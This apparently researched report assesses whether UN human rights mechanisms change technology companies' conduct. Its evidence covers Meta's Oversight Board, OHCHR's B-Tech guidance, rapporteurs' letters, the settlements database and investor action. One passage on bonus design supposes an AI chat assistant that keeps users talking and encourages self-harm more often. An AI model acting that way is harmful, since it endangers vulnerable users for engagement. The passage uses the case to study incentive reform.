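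Changes to the published rules are the easiest to get and to verify. Just over half of the recommendations with proven implementation in 2023 concerned the text of the rules. Nearly half of those still in progress concerned enforcement, meaning how moderators and automated systems apply the rules. In a case on child marriage, for example, Meta agreed to define child marriage in line with international standards, as any marriage or informal union of someone under 18, and changed both the public rule and the guidance to its reviewers. The Board also asked Meta to widen its internal definition of helping to arrange such a marriage to cover any material aid, but Meta's table still listed that request as under assessment in August 2026, twenty months after the company's first reply.

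Even changes to the wording of rules can take years. In January 2021 the Oversight Board asked Meta to align the rules of Facebook and Instagram and to show where they differed. Meta unified the two sets of rules in 2024 or early 2025.

Meta keeps its own count on looser terms, marking a recommendation "complete" whether it was implemented fully or partly. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives a total of 326 recommendations answered by the end of 2025. Its appendix lists the 89 on which the company had something to report that half-year: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term and two closed without further updates. Meta's labels can also be out of date. In August 2026 its table still listed the main "shaheed" recommendation as in progress, although the Board says it was implemented in the autumn of 2024.

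### Evidence of effects on users

Only a few recommendations in this field have led to figures on what happened to users, and the best of these figures concern penalties. Meta gives an account a "strike" when it breaks a rule, and accumulated strikes lead to restrictions. In its first policy opinion, the Board recommended milder alternatives, much as Kaye had asked companies to consider warnings and other less intrusive measures. Since early 2025, a user who breaks one of the less serious rules for the first time can avoid a strike by completing a short educational exercise. In three months, nearly three million people began the exercise and more than 80 per cent of them finished, so well over two million avoided a strike. Meta might have introduced something similar unprompted, but the Board had publicly asked for it first.

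Meta also became more open about government demands, another of Kaye's subjects. After guidance from the Board, it improved the notices that tell users when it has removed a post because a government reported it as illegal. According to Turner, the notification rate rose over one year by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram, and approached 100 per cent for content that Meta restricted under local law.

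The Board's estimates of how much speech it has freed are weaker. Its data team found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing "shaheed" was 19.5 per cent higher after the rule on the word changed. It compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 posts. But Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in late September 2024 and Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, in mid-October. Many Arabic speakers would have called them martyrs in the second period whatever Meta's rules were. The Board has no comparison group to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the rule change.

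The Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" literally wishes death on the country's Supreme Leader, but protesters used it to mean "down with Khamenei". The Oversight Board persuaded Meta to allow it during the protests that began in 2022, and Instagram posts with the slogan then rose by 29 per cent across the same pages, groups and accounts. Because the accounts were the same, a change in who was posting cannot explain the rise, but a change in how much those people had to protest about could. Shiffman and colleagues concede that to credit one recommendation with a change in Meta's figures, the Board would have to control for other influences that it cannot see.

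The Board's reach is small. It received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Most users can benefit only if Meta changes a rule or a system, and Meta can refuse to make those changes.

### The lawyers' objections

Shany and Evelyn Douek, a specialist in online speech at Stanford, both point out that human rights law was written for states, which makes it difficult to apply to companies. Article 19 lets a state limit speech to protect public order or the rights of others. It does not list keeping a site acceptable to advertisers, which is a common reason for platforms to ban nudity, or keeping a cookery forum on topic. States can also imprison people, while a user whose post is removed can usually publish it elsewhere. Kaye himself observed that moderators often have minutes to decide a case, while a court can spend weeks on one.

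Kaye answered that the Guiding Principles already adapt the standard, since they ask companies to respect rights in a way that fits their size and function. A cookery forum can easily justify removing political posts because people have plenty of other places to talk politics. The same rule is harder to justify on a platform that much of a country uses for news. He also thought human rights law gave companies a principled basis for resisting a government's demand for censorship, provided they followed the same law themselves. National law could not serve this purpose for a platform with users in every country.

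Douek also objects in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021) that the standards are loose enough to support many different outcomes. For example, a company could use the language of proportionality to defend either removing or keeping the post that gave the Taliban credit for reopening schools. A company can therefore adopt the vocabulary, keep most of its rules and gain legitimacy. The Board's members also disagree about how the law applies. In April 2025 a majority of them, but not all, supported Meta's decision to leave up two videos attacking transgender people's access to women's bathrooms and sports.

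Legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin argues that when companies present their content rules as an application of international law, political choices about speech come to look like technical questions for experts, and ordinary users and their representatives lose their say.

The record suggests that the test's demand for clear, public rules has been fairly effective, because anyone can see whether a rule is vague, and the Board has repeatedly won rewrites on that ground. The demand for proportionality leaves companies far more discretion. The test also requires a company to justify only restrictions on speech, so a company can lift a restriction without justifying the change, even if the result is more abuse of a minority. Meta's changes of January 2025 were of this kind. Critics of such changes have to rely on the ban on discrimination or on the due diligence that the Guiding Principles recommend.

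### After a change of owner, and a change of mind

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 4 November the company dismissed about half its staff, including the whole human rights team, according to Shannon Raj Singh, a lawyer on that team. In December it dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a panel of outside advisers that Kaye had cited as an example of how companies could get advice. Dorsey's 2018 commitment had depended on the people who ran the company. He had left in 2021, and no outside body could require the new owner to explain himself. The platform, which Musk renamed X, later fell in human rights benchmarks.

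Meta's commitments were harder to drop because it had a published policy and a Board with money in trust, but on 7 January 2025 it rewrote part of its rules with little warning. It ended its US fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations identified false posts, and replaced it with Community Notes, which users write. It removed bans on calling gay people mentally ill and on describing women as property. It also limited its automated scanning to more severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Zuckerberg said that the old approach had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship". According to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), the company gave no error rates or examples of overreach.

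Some of this fits Kaye's report, in which he warned that automated systems struggle with context and that broad rules on hate speech lead companies to remove too much. But he also asked companies to assess rule changes beforehand, consult the groups at risk and publish data, and the Guiding Principles recommend due diligence before a policy change. In April 2025 the Board said that Meta had acted "hastily" and had not disclosed what due diligence, if any, it had done first.

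The Board attached 17 recommendations to its decisions that month. In Meta's table of 7 August 2026, nearly fourteen months after the company's formal replies, ten were still under assessment. Meta had refused two, one of which would have required reviewers to treat the most serious attacks as aimed at a whole group unless the post clearly meant only a minority of it. Four were in progress, and Meta had committed to carry out three of them in full and one in part. Meta had completed only one, adding a Polish racial slur to a list, which it counted as partial implementation.

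Three of the ten recommendations under assessment asked Meta for the due diligence it should have done before adopting the new rules. The Board wanted Meta to study how the rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and refugees, and people in countries outside the West, to reduce those risks, and to report back every six months. Two reports would have been due by August 2026, but Meta had not yet agreed to the request. A fourth recommendation, also still under assessment, asked Meta to compare the speed, accuracy and volume of Community Notes with those of fact-checking.

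Meta's policy has not changed in the same way. In its human rights report for 2025, Meta (2026) still presents its work as progress on its commitments to the Guiding Principles. Someone who read only such documents would conclude that the company's position had not changed since 2021.

Meta consulted the Oversight Board before taking Community Notes abroad. In the second half of 2025 the Board agreed to advise on which countries to leave out. It recommended that Meta withhold notes where they could create or heighten a risk to users until Meta could show that it had reduced the risk, and it favoured a slow start elsewhere. Meta accepted this in part in June 2026. By September it had announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, and the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a public statement in response. In October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued another statement,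 on elections, after Meta's handling of the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement, and of elections in Brazil.

The Oversight Board can still overrule Meta on individual posts. In its 2026 decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it found that Facebook should remove a deepfake of a local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. But Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, argued in Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) that effective oversight of hundreds of millions of users would have to be much bigger and faster, and have the power to change how the platforms work.

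## Whether companies use the UN human rights office's technology guidance

Since 2019 OHCHR has issued guidance for technology companies through its B-Tech project. The guidance mostly concerns decisions that outsiders cannot see, such as how a product works, which customers may buy it and how sales teams earn bonuses. Changes in these decisions are harder for researchers to detect than changes to Facebook's content rules, which anyone can read.

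### What B-Tech has produced

B-Tech began with seven foundational papers. They explain the Guiding Principles to technology companies and discuss how to find and reduce the harm that customers may do with a product. They also cover remedies for people who are harmed, government regulation and business models. According to UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, B-Tech later added a discussion group for large companies, public webinars, a tool for investors, a working group with campaigners, a programme for Africa, and work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). It has also been preparing a tool for policymakers to check draft laws against the Guiding Principles.

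In its 2022 report to the Human Rights Council, *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, OHCHR stresses that due diligence covers what customers do with a product, because most harm from digital technology occurs when people use it. One of its examples is an employer who uses social networking tools to monitor and intimidate staff.

*Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks* is the most demanding of the papers. It defines a business model as what a company offers and to whom, how it delivers this, and how it makes money. It compares some technology companies with fast fashion retailers, which promise new styles at very low prices and, to keep that promise, put so much pressure on suppliers that the suppliers struggle to guarantee basic labour rights. A human rights policy cannot fix such a problem if the business model stays the same.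 OHCHR therefore wants directors and founders involved as well as human rights staff, and it expects a company that cannot reduce the risks within its existing model to change the model.

According to the paper, business leaders should be ready to review pay incentives, test designs for the risk of severe harm, examine plans to enter new markets, work with others on industry standards, and avoid lobbying against laws that would protect the people their business puts at risk.

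### Following the recommendation on pay

OHCHR wants companies to reward top managers and product, marketing and sales teams for preventing harm as well as for raising revenue. Suppose a company runs an AI chat service and pays a product manager a bonus of $1,000 for every 1 per cent rise in the time people spend on it. The manager proposes that the assistant end every reply with a question to keep people talking. In a trial, time spent rises by 5 per cent, but conversations in which the assistant encourages self-harm rise from 200 to 400 per million. If the company launches the feature, the manager still earns a $5,000 bonus.

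To follow the recommendation, the company first has to notice that the bonus is part of the problem. It would need to look at the trial data alongside its pay rules and talk to users, parents and clinicians. Then it has to change the formula. If it deducts $50 for each additional harmful conversation per million, the manager's bonus for launching the feature becomes

5 × $1,000 − 200 × $50 = −$5,000.

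The manager now loses money by launching, so they have a reason to fix the feature or drop it. The executives who set the growth target need a similar rule, or they will press for the launch anyway. Someone other than the manager should count the harmful conversations, since a person who loses $50 for each one would be tempted to define them narrowly. The company should then check whether the number falls and publish enough for outsiders to judge the result.

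OHCHR does not say how much of anyone's pay should depend on preventing harm or how a company should measure that prevention. It acknowledges that companies, investors, campaigners and governments still have to agree on what counts as reasonable action in practice. A company could deduct $1 per conversation, pay the manager $4,800 for launching the feature, and say that it had reviewed its incentives. Outsiders would have trouble telling this from a serious review, because companies listed in the United States disclose how they pay their top executives but rarely publish a product manager's bonus formula.

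### Who takes part

B-Tech's Community of Practice, a discussion group for large companies, is the best evidence that companies pay attention to the guidance. OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech presents the Tech Company Community of Practice (CoP)* (2021) lists twelve participants that year: Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, Ericsson, Facebook, Google, HPE, Microsoft, Salesforce, Twitter, Verizon and Vodafone. The twelve also met a group of special procedures experts, who explained their work and asked the companies questions.

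Ten of the twelve were American, and none was mainly a surveillance business or an AI developer. Many already had staff working on human rights. The companies B-Tech most needed to reach were largely outside this group. OHCHR told the Council in 2022 that "much of the sector has not engaged" with the human rights risks of its activities, and that surveillance companies were becoming less transparent.

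Participants also help shape the guidance, since one purpose of the group is to inform B-Tech's recommendations. This probably makes the recommendations more practical, but it means that when a participant's practice matches the guidance, the guidance may have been based on that practice. Companies have other reasons to attend too. UN Today lists benefits including a "safe space" for discussion, a voice in debates about regulation and a chance to build goodwill.

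The meetings are confidential, according to OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech launches Community of Practice with tech company representatives* (2021), and the case studies that come out of them do not identify the company. Staff may speak more frankly as a result, but outsiders cannot trace a particular decision back to the guidance. Twitter took part, but it lost its whole human rights team in November 2022, about eighteen months after the group's launch.

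B-Tech is still trying to reach the people who design products. In July 2026 it launched a programme on AI product design with BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), a summary of the day's events in Geneva, reports that industry speakers said human rights considerations were moving from policy into product workflows, but it does not name their companies or give an example. Of the 180 attendees, 17 came from industry. The programme's practical guide to due diligence is due in early 2027, more than seven years after B-Tech began.

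### Citations and impact assessments

OHCHR told the Council in 2022 that a growing number of technology companies were publishing human rights policies that refer explicitly to the Guiding Principles. It cited OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech Community of Practice reflections on status of business respect* (2021), a note drawn from the company group's own discussions. OHCHR used the same sentence as the note but left out the qualification "but not all". The trend may well be real, and Facebook's 2021 policy is one example, but the evidence given to the Council was the companies' view of their own industry. OHCHR also cited a submission from Meta for its statement that some companies publish human rights impact assessments.

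A company that cites the Guiding Principles has not necessarily used B-Tech's papers on them, and B-Tech's own strongest claim of influence is about the Principles rather than the papers. In a September 2023 statement on AI, B-Tech wrote that the Principles had "driven" companies to carry out risk assessments based on human rights due diligence (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence*, 2023). Its two examples were an assessment of a Google tool that recognises celebrities' faces and one that Microsoft commissioned of its cloud and AI services for businesses.

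Both examples support the claim that companies use the Principles to organise assessments, which is a change in procedure. The Google assessment dates from 2019, before B-Tech published its foundational papers, so those papers cannot have influenced it. B-Tech did not say what either company changed after reading the findings.

BSR, which carried out the Google assessment, knows the subject well, but it has a commercial interest because it gains clients when companies believe they need assessments. In *Applying the UNGPs to Technology*, written around the time of the 2022 report, BSR said it had experience of around 100 human rights assessments with technology companies. It also helped develop B-Tech's 2023 papers on generative AI, along with Shift and the Global Network Initiative, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024). If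 a BSR assessment resembles B-Tech's guidance, the most likely reason is that the same people worked on both.

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) identifies the effects on people, consults those affected, ranks the effects and determines what action is appropriate, much as the Guiding Principles recommend. But it covers a whole industry, from the suppliers of AI systems to their users, and no single company is accountable for the findings. To show it had followed the guidance, a company would have to publish what it did in response to an assessment of its own product, and later whether that worked.

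Few outsiders can check whether companies use the guidance. From submissions it received in 2022, OHCHR concluded that the lack of public detail about how technology companies conduct due diligence made it difficult to assess whether the process was effective. Companies also keep consulting the same few campaign groups, which tires the groups out and uses up their resources, and many companies have no direct relationship with the people most at risk in poorer countries. The evidence so far shows that companies take part in B-Tech, cite the Guiding Principles and commission assessments, but not that B-Tech's guidance changed how any company treated people.

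### What staff can tell researchers

Interviews could fill part of this gap, because staff know about arguments that never appear in public documents. Before B-Tech's papers came out, Rikke Frank Jørgensen, a researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, interviewed people at Google and Facebook. She found that they saw human rights mainly as protecting users from governments, and gave less attention to the effects of their own business practices. Kaye found much the same in 2018. B-Tech's paper on business models was meant to address this neglect.

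The company group's notes are a more recent but limited source. OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech Community of Practice reflections on strategic aspects of business respect* (2021) draws on three two-hour sessions held that April and May. According to the group's note on the state of the industry, the people who lead human rights work in technology companies are generally responsible for building it into processes across the business. They are reliable sources on what their job involves, but less reliable on whether the work succeeds, because they have a professional interest in believing it does and their employers would prefer them to say so.

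A human rights lead can describe advising against a contract, but may not know why the sales director dropped it. The customer might have run out of money, for example. Researchers would learn more by asking about specific decisions, with dates, and by also asking the engineers and sales staff who had to give something up. People who have left the company can usually speak more freely, though those who left because they lost the argument may give a biased account. Researchers also can't learn much about companies with no human rights staff from interviews at two companies or meetings with twelve that volunteered.

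### AI developers and Türk's letter

Among developers of advanced AI models, Google, Microsoft and Meta have all based human rights policies or programmes on the Guiding Principles. All three were already large and had human rights staff before the current race to build such models, and they belonged to the 2021 company group. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, did not take part that year.

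A newer developer's safety framework does not replace a human rights policy. A safety framework typically covers catastrophic misuse or loss of control, while a human rights policy should also cover the workers who label training data, the people whose writing and photographs a model learns from, and the people a customer's system wrongly flags as criminals. Mentioning human rights in a list of company values would also fall short of the policy the Guiding Principles recommend.

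B-Tech published three papers aimed at AI developers in 2023. They cover responsible development, the human rights harms connected to generative AI, and company practice, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*. The 2026 product design programme deals with products that companies build on top of existing models, so it will offer less guidance on how developers train and test the models.

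In a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*), Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He called for agreed red lines, independent verification and closer industry cooperation on security. He also complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI, but he did not name them or their companies. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, listed Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the top AI companies. The News International's *UN rights chief names 4 AI giants* (2026) wrongly attributed that list to Türk. He did not mention the Guiding Principles or B-Tech in the part of the speech about AI.

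A week later Türk wrote to governments and AI developers, urging them to work through international forums on rules for frontier models. An AFP report on the letter, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026), does not list the recipients or include any company's reply. By then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. AFP linked Amodei's call to the outcry after an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety.

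On 23 September, nine days after the letter, Altman and other AI developers urged the UN Security Council to establish international safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. This is weak evidence that Türk influenced them, even though they appeared to agree with him. Altman had warned of extinction risks well before the speech, and Türk himself was repeating concerns that he credited to the industry. Better evidence would be a developer citing the letter as a reason for accepting something it had previously resisted, such as independent verification of its safety claims. In November Türk was still complaining that a few "tech barons" held the power over AI, as Kitson (2026) reported in *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*.

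## What happens when the UN writes to or lists a company

Türk wrote to AI developers as a group, but Special Rapporteurs usually write to one company about what it may have done to particular people. Since 2020, OHCHR has also published a list of companies that do business in Israeli settlements. Researchers can see which companies the UN named and when, so they have a better chance of detecting an effect from these letters and the list than from general guidance.

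### How a letter works

The process usually starts when a campaign group, a lawyer or the people affected send information to a Special Rapporteur. Experts whose subjects overlap often write together, as they did for 596 of the 665 letters sent in 2024. A letter sets out the allegations, questions, the human rights standards that apply and a request for follow-up action, as UN Special Procedures (2023) explained to a non-state recipient. The experts can write about harm that has happened, is continuing or is likely to happen.

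Most letters become public after 60 days, which gives the company time to answer. OHCHR then posts the letter and any reply in an online database that goes back to the UN Human Rights Council's September 2011 session. According to the Council, users can search the database by mandate, country, region and date. Those categories do not include industry, so anyone looking for every letter to a technology company probably has to pick them out by hand.

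### How often companies answer

In 2023 the experts sent 163 letters to 150 companies and other non-state recipients. By 10 January 2024, recipients had replied to 58 of those letters, or 36 per cent, according to the UN Human Rights Council. The reply rate for all recipients, including governments, was 47 per cent. Some governments replied at a lower rate than the non-state recipients. The United States answered nine of its 33 letters, and Israel answered none of its ten.

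Seven of the recipients were technology companies. Amazon, DoorDash (a delivery service) and NSO Group (the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware) replied. Google, TikTok, Omegle (a video-chat site) and Telegram (a messaging service that received two letters) did not. The letters to Amazon and DoorDash concerned low pay, so two of the three replies had little to do with technology. A company that received its letter late in the year may have replied after the cut-off. Seven companies are too few to show whether the sector differs from others.

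A larger body of evidence concerns letters from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit organisation. When campaigners accuse a company and it has not responded publicly, the Centre invites it to do so and posts the reply beside the accusation. Kamminga's *Company Responses to Human Rights Reports* analysed all 1,877 invitations from 2005 to January 2014. Companies answered 1,317 of them, or 70 per cent, and the rate barely changed over the period. The Centre's *Company Response Mechanism* puts the rate at 63 per cent for all years, so companies have probably become less responsive since Kamminga's study.

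| Who wrote | Letters | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| UN experts, to all recipients, 2023 | 723 | 47% |
| UN experts, to non-state recipients, 2023 | 163 | 36% |
| UN experts, to technology companies, 2023 | 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Resource Centre, to all companies, 2005 to January 2014 | 1,877 | 70% |
| Resource Centre, to information technology companies, same period | about 300 | 68% |

The Centre's staff chase replies with repeated messages and phone calls, while the UN figures count replies only up to a fixed date. The UN figures also include development banks and armed groups. The difference in reply rates therefore does not necessarily mean that companies take the UN less seriously than they take a non-profit.

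Kamminga's results only partly support the idea that consumer brands respond most to bad publicity. Food and drink companies had the highest response rate of any sector, 86 per cent. But Apple, one of the best-known brands in the world, answered a third of its 12 invitations, while Microsoft answered three-quarters of the same number. Companies that had joined the UN Global Compact, a self-selected group, answered 88 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of all replies mentioned the Guiding Principles, which did not exist for the first six years of the sample.

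One exchange did have a visible result. In 2012 the Centre wrote to 11 companies about the US Chamber of Commerce's lobbying against a rule on minerals from conflict zones. Seven replied, and Microsoft, General Electric and Motorola Solutions distanced themselves from the Chamber's position. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule soon afterwards. Kamminga credits the replies with helping, and they may have, but the Dodd-Frank Act already required such a rule. The three companies changed only what they said in public.

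A reply is weak evidence of how a company behaves. The Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company, sent the UN experts a substantive reply in 2023, and Goldman Sachs did not. Kamminga warns that pressure to respond may just produce more form letters from public relations departments. The Centre cautions that its response rate does not reflect a company's conduct. The UN's annual figures count replies but do not record what companies did next.

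### The settlements database

A company that ignores a letter may hear nothing more, but OHCHR can list a company in its settlements database whether or not the company replies. The Human Rights Council requested the database in March 2016. It covers ten kinds of business activity connected with Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territory, such as supplying building equipment, supplying surveillance equipment for checkpoints, lending money for housing, and providing services that help maintain the settlements. The UN regards the settlements as illegal under international law, which Israel disputes.

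According to OHCHR's *Database of all business enterprises involved in the activities* (2020), staff reviewed 321 companies and wrote to 188 between September 2017 and October 2018, setting out the alleged facts and allowing 60 days for an answer. They then listed the 112 companies that they had "reasonable grounds to believe" were involved. This is a much lower standard than a criminal court's, and OHCHR stressed that the list is not a legal judgment. The Council had wanted the report by early 2017, but it appeared in February 2020. Over 90 organisations protested at the delay, arguing among other things that investors needed the data, according to *UN High Commissioner must release database into business activities in settlements*, a statement published by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinationals.

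Ninety-four of the 112 companies were Israeli. The foreign ones included the travel platforms Airbnb, Booking.com, Expedia, TripAdvisor and Opodo, which OHCHR listed for services that support the settlements. OHCHR listed Motorola Solutions, an American maker of police radios and security systems, for surveillance equipment. The list also included Israeli telephone companies such as Bezeq, Cellcom and Partner.

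| Edition | Companies assessed | Companies listed | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 188 | 112 | – | – |
| June 2023 | 112 | 97 | 0 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 215 | 158 | 68 | 7 |
| September 2026 | – | 214 | 61 | 5 |

Changes in the total are a poor guide to how much business companies do in the settlements. In 2023 OHCHR had no budget for a full update and reviewed only the companies already listed, so the total could only fall. In 2025 it had 596 names from public submissions but only enough money to assess 215. Farge (2026) reported in *UN expands list of companies linked to Israeli settlements* that the latest edition grew to 214 companies. Since 61 were new, five must have left.

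The big cloud and AI companies were not on the 2020 or 2023 lists, and later rounds have concentrated on other industries. The 2025 round covered construction, property, mining and quarrying, according to the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR, 2025). The 2026 round covered farming, transport, storage, waste, energy, food and hospitality, according to Anadolu Agency's *BM, Filistin topraklarındaki yasa dışı İsrail yerleşimleriyle bağlantılı şirketlerin listesini güncelledi*. The database can therefore show how travel platforms and telephone companies respond to being named, but not yet how Google or Microsoft would.

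Most listed companies have not engaged with OHCHR. OHCHR (2023) reported that 13 of the 112 answered its letters about the review, and some of those only objected to its mandate. In the 2025 round it received additional information from 18 businesses, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Nada Al-Nashif, the Deputy High Commissioner, told the Council that "many" of the companies OHCHR screened had taken the chance to respond, according to a summary of the session by GCHRAGD, a Geneva organisation (*High Commissioner's Report on the Database of all Business Enterprises*, 2025). She also said that OHCHR had engaged with 38 businesses over the previous year, so the figure of 18 may leave out some conversations.

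### Why companies left the list

OHCHR removes a company from the list when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the company has stopped the activity or is stopping. Removal is therefore better evidence of conduct than a reply from the company, but it doesn't show why the company stopped.

General Mills, the American food company, left the UN list in 2023. In 2022 it had sold its stake in an Israeli joint venture that made dough products in the Atarot industrial zone. Campaigners who had organised a boycott claimed the sale as a victory, while the company said it was following its global business strategy. The boycott, the UN listing and the strategy could all have contributed to the sale.

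Other changes on the list reflect corporate structure. When OHCHR removes a subsidiary, it also removes a parent company that was listed only because of that subsidiary. Alstom, the French train maker, stayed on in 2023 after its subsidiary Citadis Israel was removed, because by then it was also the parent of Bombardier Transportation Israel. Alstom came off in 2025, as did Opodo, while Airbnb, Booking.com and TripAdvisor remained (AFP, 2025). *UN list of companies involved in West Bank settlements grows by a third* (Shehadi, 2026) reports that Booking.com was still listed in September 2026. The four travel platforms sell much the same service and came under the same UN criticism, so the listing cannot have been enough by itself to make a travel company end the business that put it on the list.

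Fifteen departures out of 112 companies in just over three years, and seven out of 97 in the next two, may be ordinary turnover. Companies sell factories and close branches for many reasons, and nobody has published a comparable figure for businesses in the settlements that OHCHR did not list. But the count also misses companies that left before publication. Several told OHCHR during its first review that they were no longer involved, and it dropped those whose information it accepted, without naming them. If the threat of being listed had an effect, it would have been strongest then, and outsiders cannot see it.

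Companies can also face pressure to stay in the settlements, as Airbnb did. In November 2018 it announced that it would remove about 200 homes in West Bank settlements from its site. The UN list was more than a year away, but OHCHR had finished writing to the companies under review the month before, so Airbnb probably knew that it might be named. Campaigners had also pressed it for years, and Human Rights Watch was about to publish a report on its settlement listings. Then Jewish hosts and would-be guests sued Airbnb in the United States for discrimination, and Florida put it on an official list of companies that boycott Israel. In April 2019 Airbnb settled the lawsuits and kept the homes on its site, promising to give its profits from them to humanitarian organisations. Airbnb's decision to leave had led to lawsuits and a state penalty, while staying put it on the UN list, which carries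 no penalty.

### What investors did with the list

The list has more effect when customers or investors act on it. Farge, writing for Reuters, calls the database highly sensitive because campaigners could use it for boycotts or divestment. Israel objects that the list unfairly vilifies companies that operate legally, according to The Citizen's *More than 150 companies have ties to Israeli settlements, UN database shows*.

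The clearest investor response came from KLP, Norway's largest pension company. In July 2021 it sold its holdings in 16 companies linked to the settlements, including Motorola Solutions, Alstom, several Israeli banks and the telephone companies Bezeq, Cellcom and Partner. KLP cited the UN database and then assessed each company itself. The database therefore had a traceable effect on an investor, but its effect on the companies is harder to find. The holdings were together worth about $32 million, while Motorola Solutions alone had a market value of more than $30 billion. Motorola Solutions was still on the UN list four years later.

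Norway paused ethical exclusions from its much larger sovereign wealth fund when they came close to the big technology companies. In August 2025, on the advice of its ethics council, the fund excluded the equipment maker Caterpillar and five Israeli banks. In November, parliament suspended such exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, because of their work for Israel. All three were among the fund's largest holdings.

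The list may also affect companies through compliance software. OpenSanctions, which supplies data for checking customers and business partners, republishes the UN list and checks it for changes every week. It includes the list in collections of regulatory watchlists, debarred companies, and "Warrants and Criminal Entities", although OHCHR makes no criminal findings. A bank that screens a new customer against this data could find a match and ask questions, or turn the customer away, even if no one there has read the UN report. There is no public record of how often this happens.

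Shareholders who keep their stock can vote. At Amazon's 2022 annual meeting, about 40 per cent of votes supported a request for an independent report on how the company checks whether customers use its surveillance and cloud products to violate human rights. At Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, about a quarter of votes supported a similar request for a report on its human rights due diligence. Both companies opposed the requests, which would not have been binding even with a majority, but a board would find it hard to dismiss 40 per cent as the view of a few activists. Press coverage probably influenced the votes more than any UN document did, though the resolutions ask for the kind of review that the Guiding Principles recommend. Other investors use human rights benchmark scores in a similar way.

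Share prices might show whether investors in general care about the list, but the timing makes this hard to study. OHCHR published the first edition on 12 February 2020, about a week before the pandemic began to drive markets down. Travel companies fell especially hard, so a researcher could learn much about Booking, Expedia or TripAdvisor only from the first few days. Airbnb did not go public until that December. Investors had also known for two years that a list was coming and could guess some of the names, so share prices may already have reflected part of any loss.

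### Albanese's report and her letters to companies

In mid-2025 Francesca Albanese, Special Rapporteur on the Palestinian territories since 2022, published a report in which she argued that companies were profiting from Israel's occupation and from what she called genocide in Gaza. She named arms makers, banks, energy companies, universities and technology companies. She described the cloud and AI services that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon supply to the Israeli government, and also criticised IBM, Palantir and NSO Group. She had written to more than 45 of the organisations she named and received 15 replies, about the same rate as for letters to companies in general.

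Albanese went further than the Guiding Principles, which recommend that companies try to use their influence before leaving. She argued that companies should end their involvement because the International Court of Justice had found the occupation unlawful in 2024. She also urged the International Criminal Court (ICC) and national courts to investigate executives. A company could accept the Guiding Principles and still reject her conclusions. Google's leadership rejected them, and its co-founder Sergey Brin told staff on an internal forum to be careful about citing the UN, which he called transparently antisemitic. Her report was one of several pressures on Microsoft before it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025.

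On 9 July 2025, Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, imposed sanctions on Albanese under an executive order aimed at the ICC. The sanctions freeze any assets she has in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with her. Rubio accused her of working directly with the ICC to prosecute Americans and Israelis without their countries' consent, and of antisemitism and support for terrorism, which she denies. He also cited her letters to companies, calling them threatening and their accusations unfounded.

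The government's complaint about the letters has some basis. Albanese was also urging prosecutors to investigate companies and their executives, so executives who received a letter could reasonably have felt threatened, especially if they thought her facts were wrong. But the ICC's prosecutor and judges decide for themselves whether to act on a Special Rapporteur's recommendation. Writing to companies about alleged abuses is also an ordinary part of the job, as the 163 letters to non-state recipients in 2023 show. Albanese's defenders add that a 1946 UN treaty protects experts from legal action over what they say and write in their work. The UN's spokesperson called sanctions against its experts unacceptable.

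Albanese's husband and daughter challenged the sanctions in a federal court in Washington on 25 February 2026, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *L.C. v. Trump* (2026). Outside groups asked to submit arguments, including UN Watch, a long-standing critic of Albanese, and Democracy for the Arab World Now, a human rights group. UN Watch attached a complaint from a separate lawsuit against her by Christian Friends of Israeli Communities. On 13 May, Judge Richard Leon ruled that the sanctions violated her right to free expression. He wrote that she had "done nothing more than speak", according to Common Dreams' *'Albanese Has Done Nothing More Than Speak!'* (2026).

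The US government took Francesca Albanese off its sanctions list, but an appeals court suspended the ruling against the sanctions, and the Treasury restored them on 27 May (Firmin, 2026, *Trump Administration Weaponises Sanctions Against Human Rights*). In mid-June the appeals court again sided with the government, leaving the sanctions in force (Ben-David, 2026, *Francesca Albanese loses legal bid to maintain suspension of US sanctions*).

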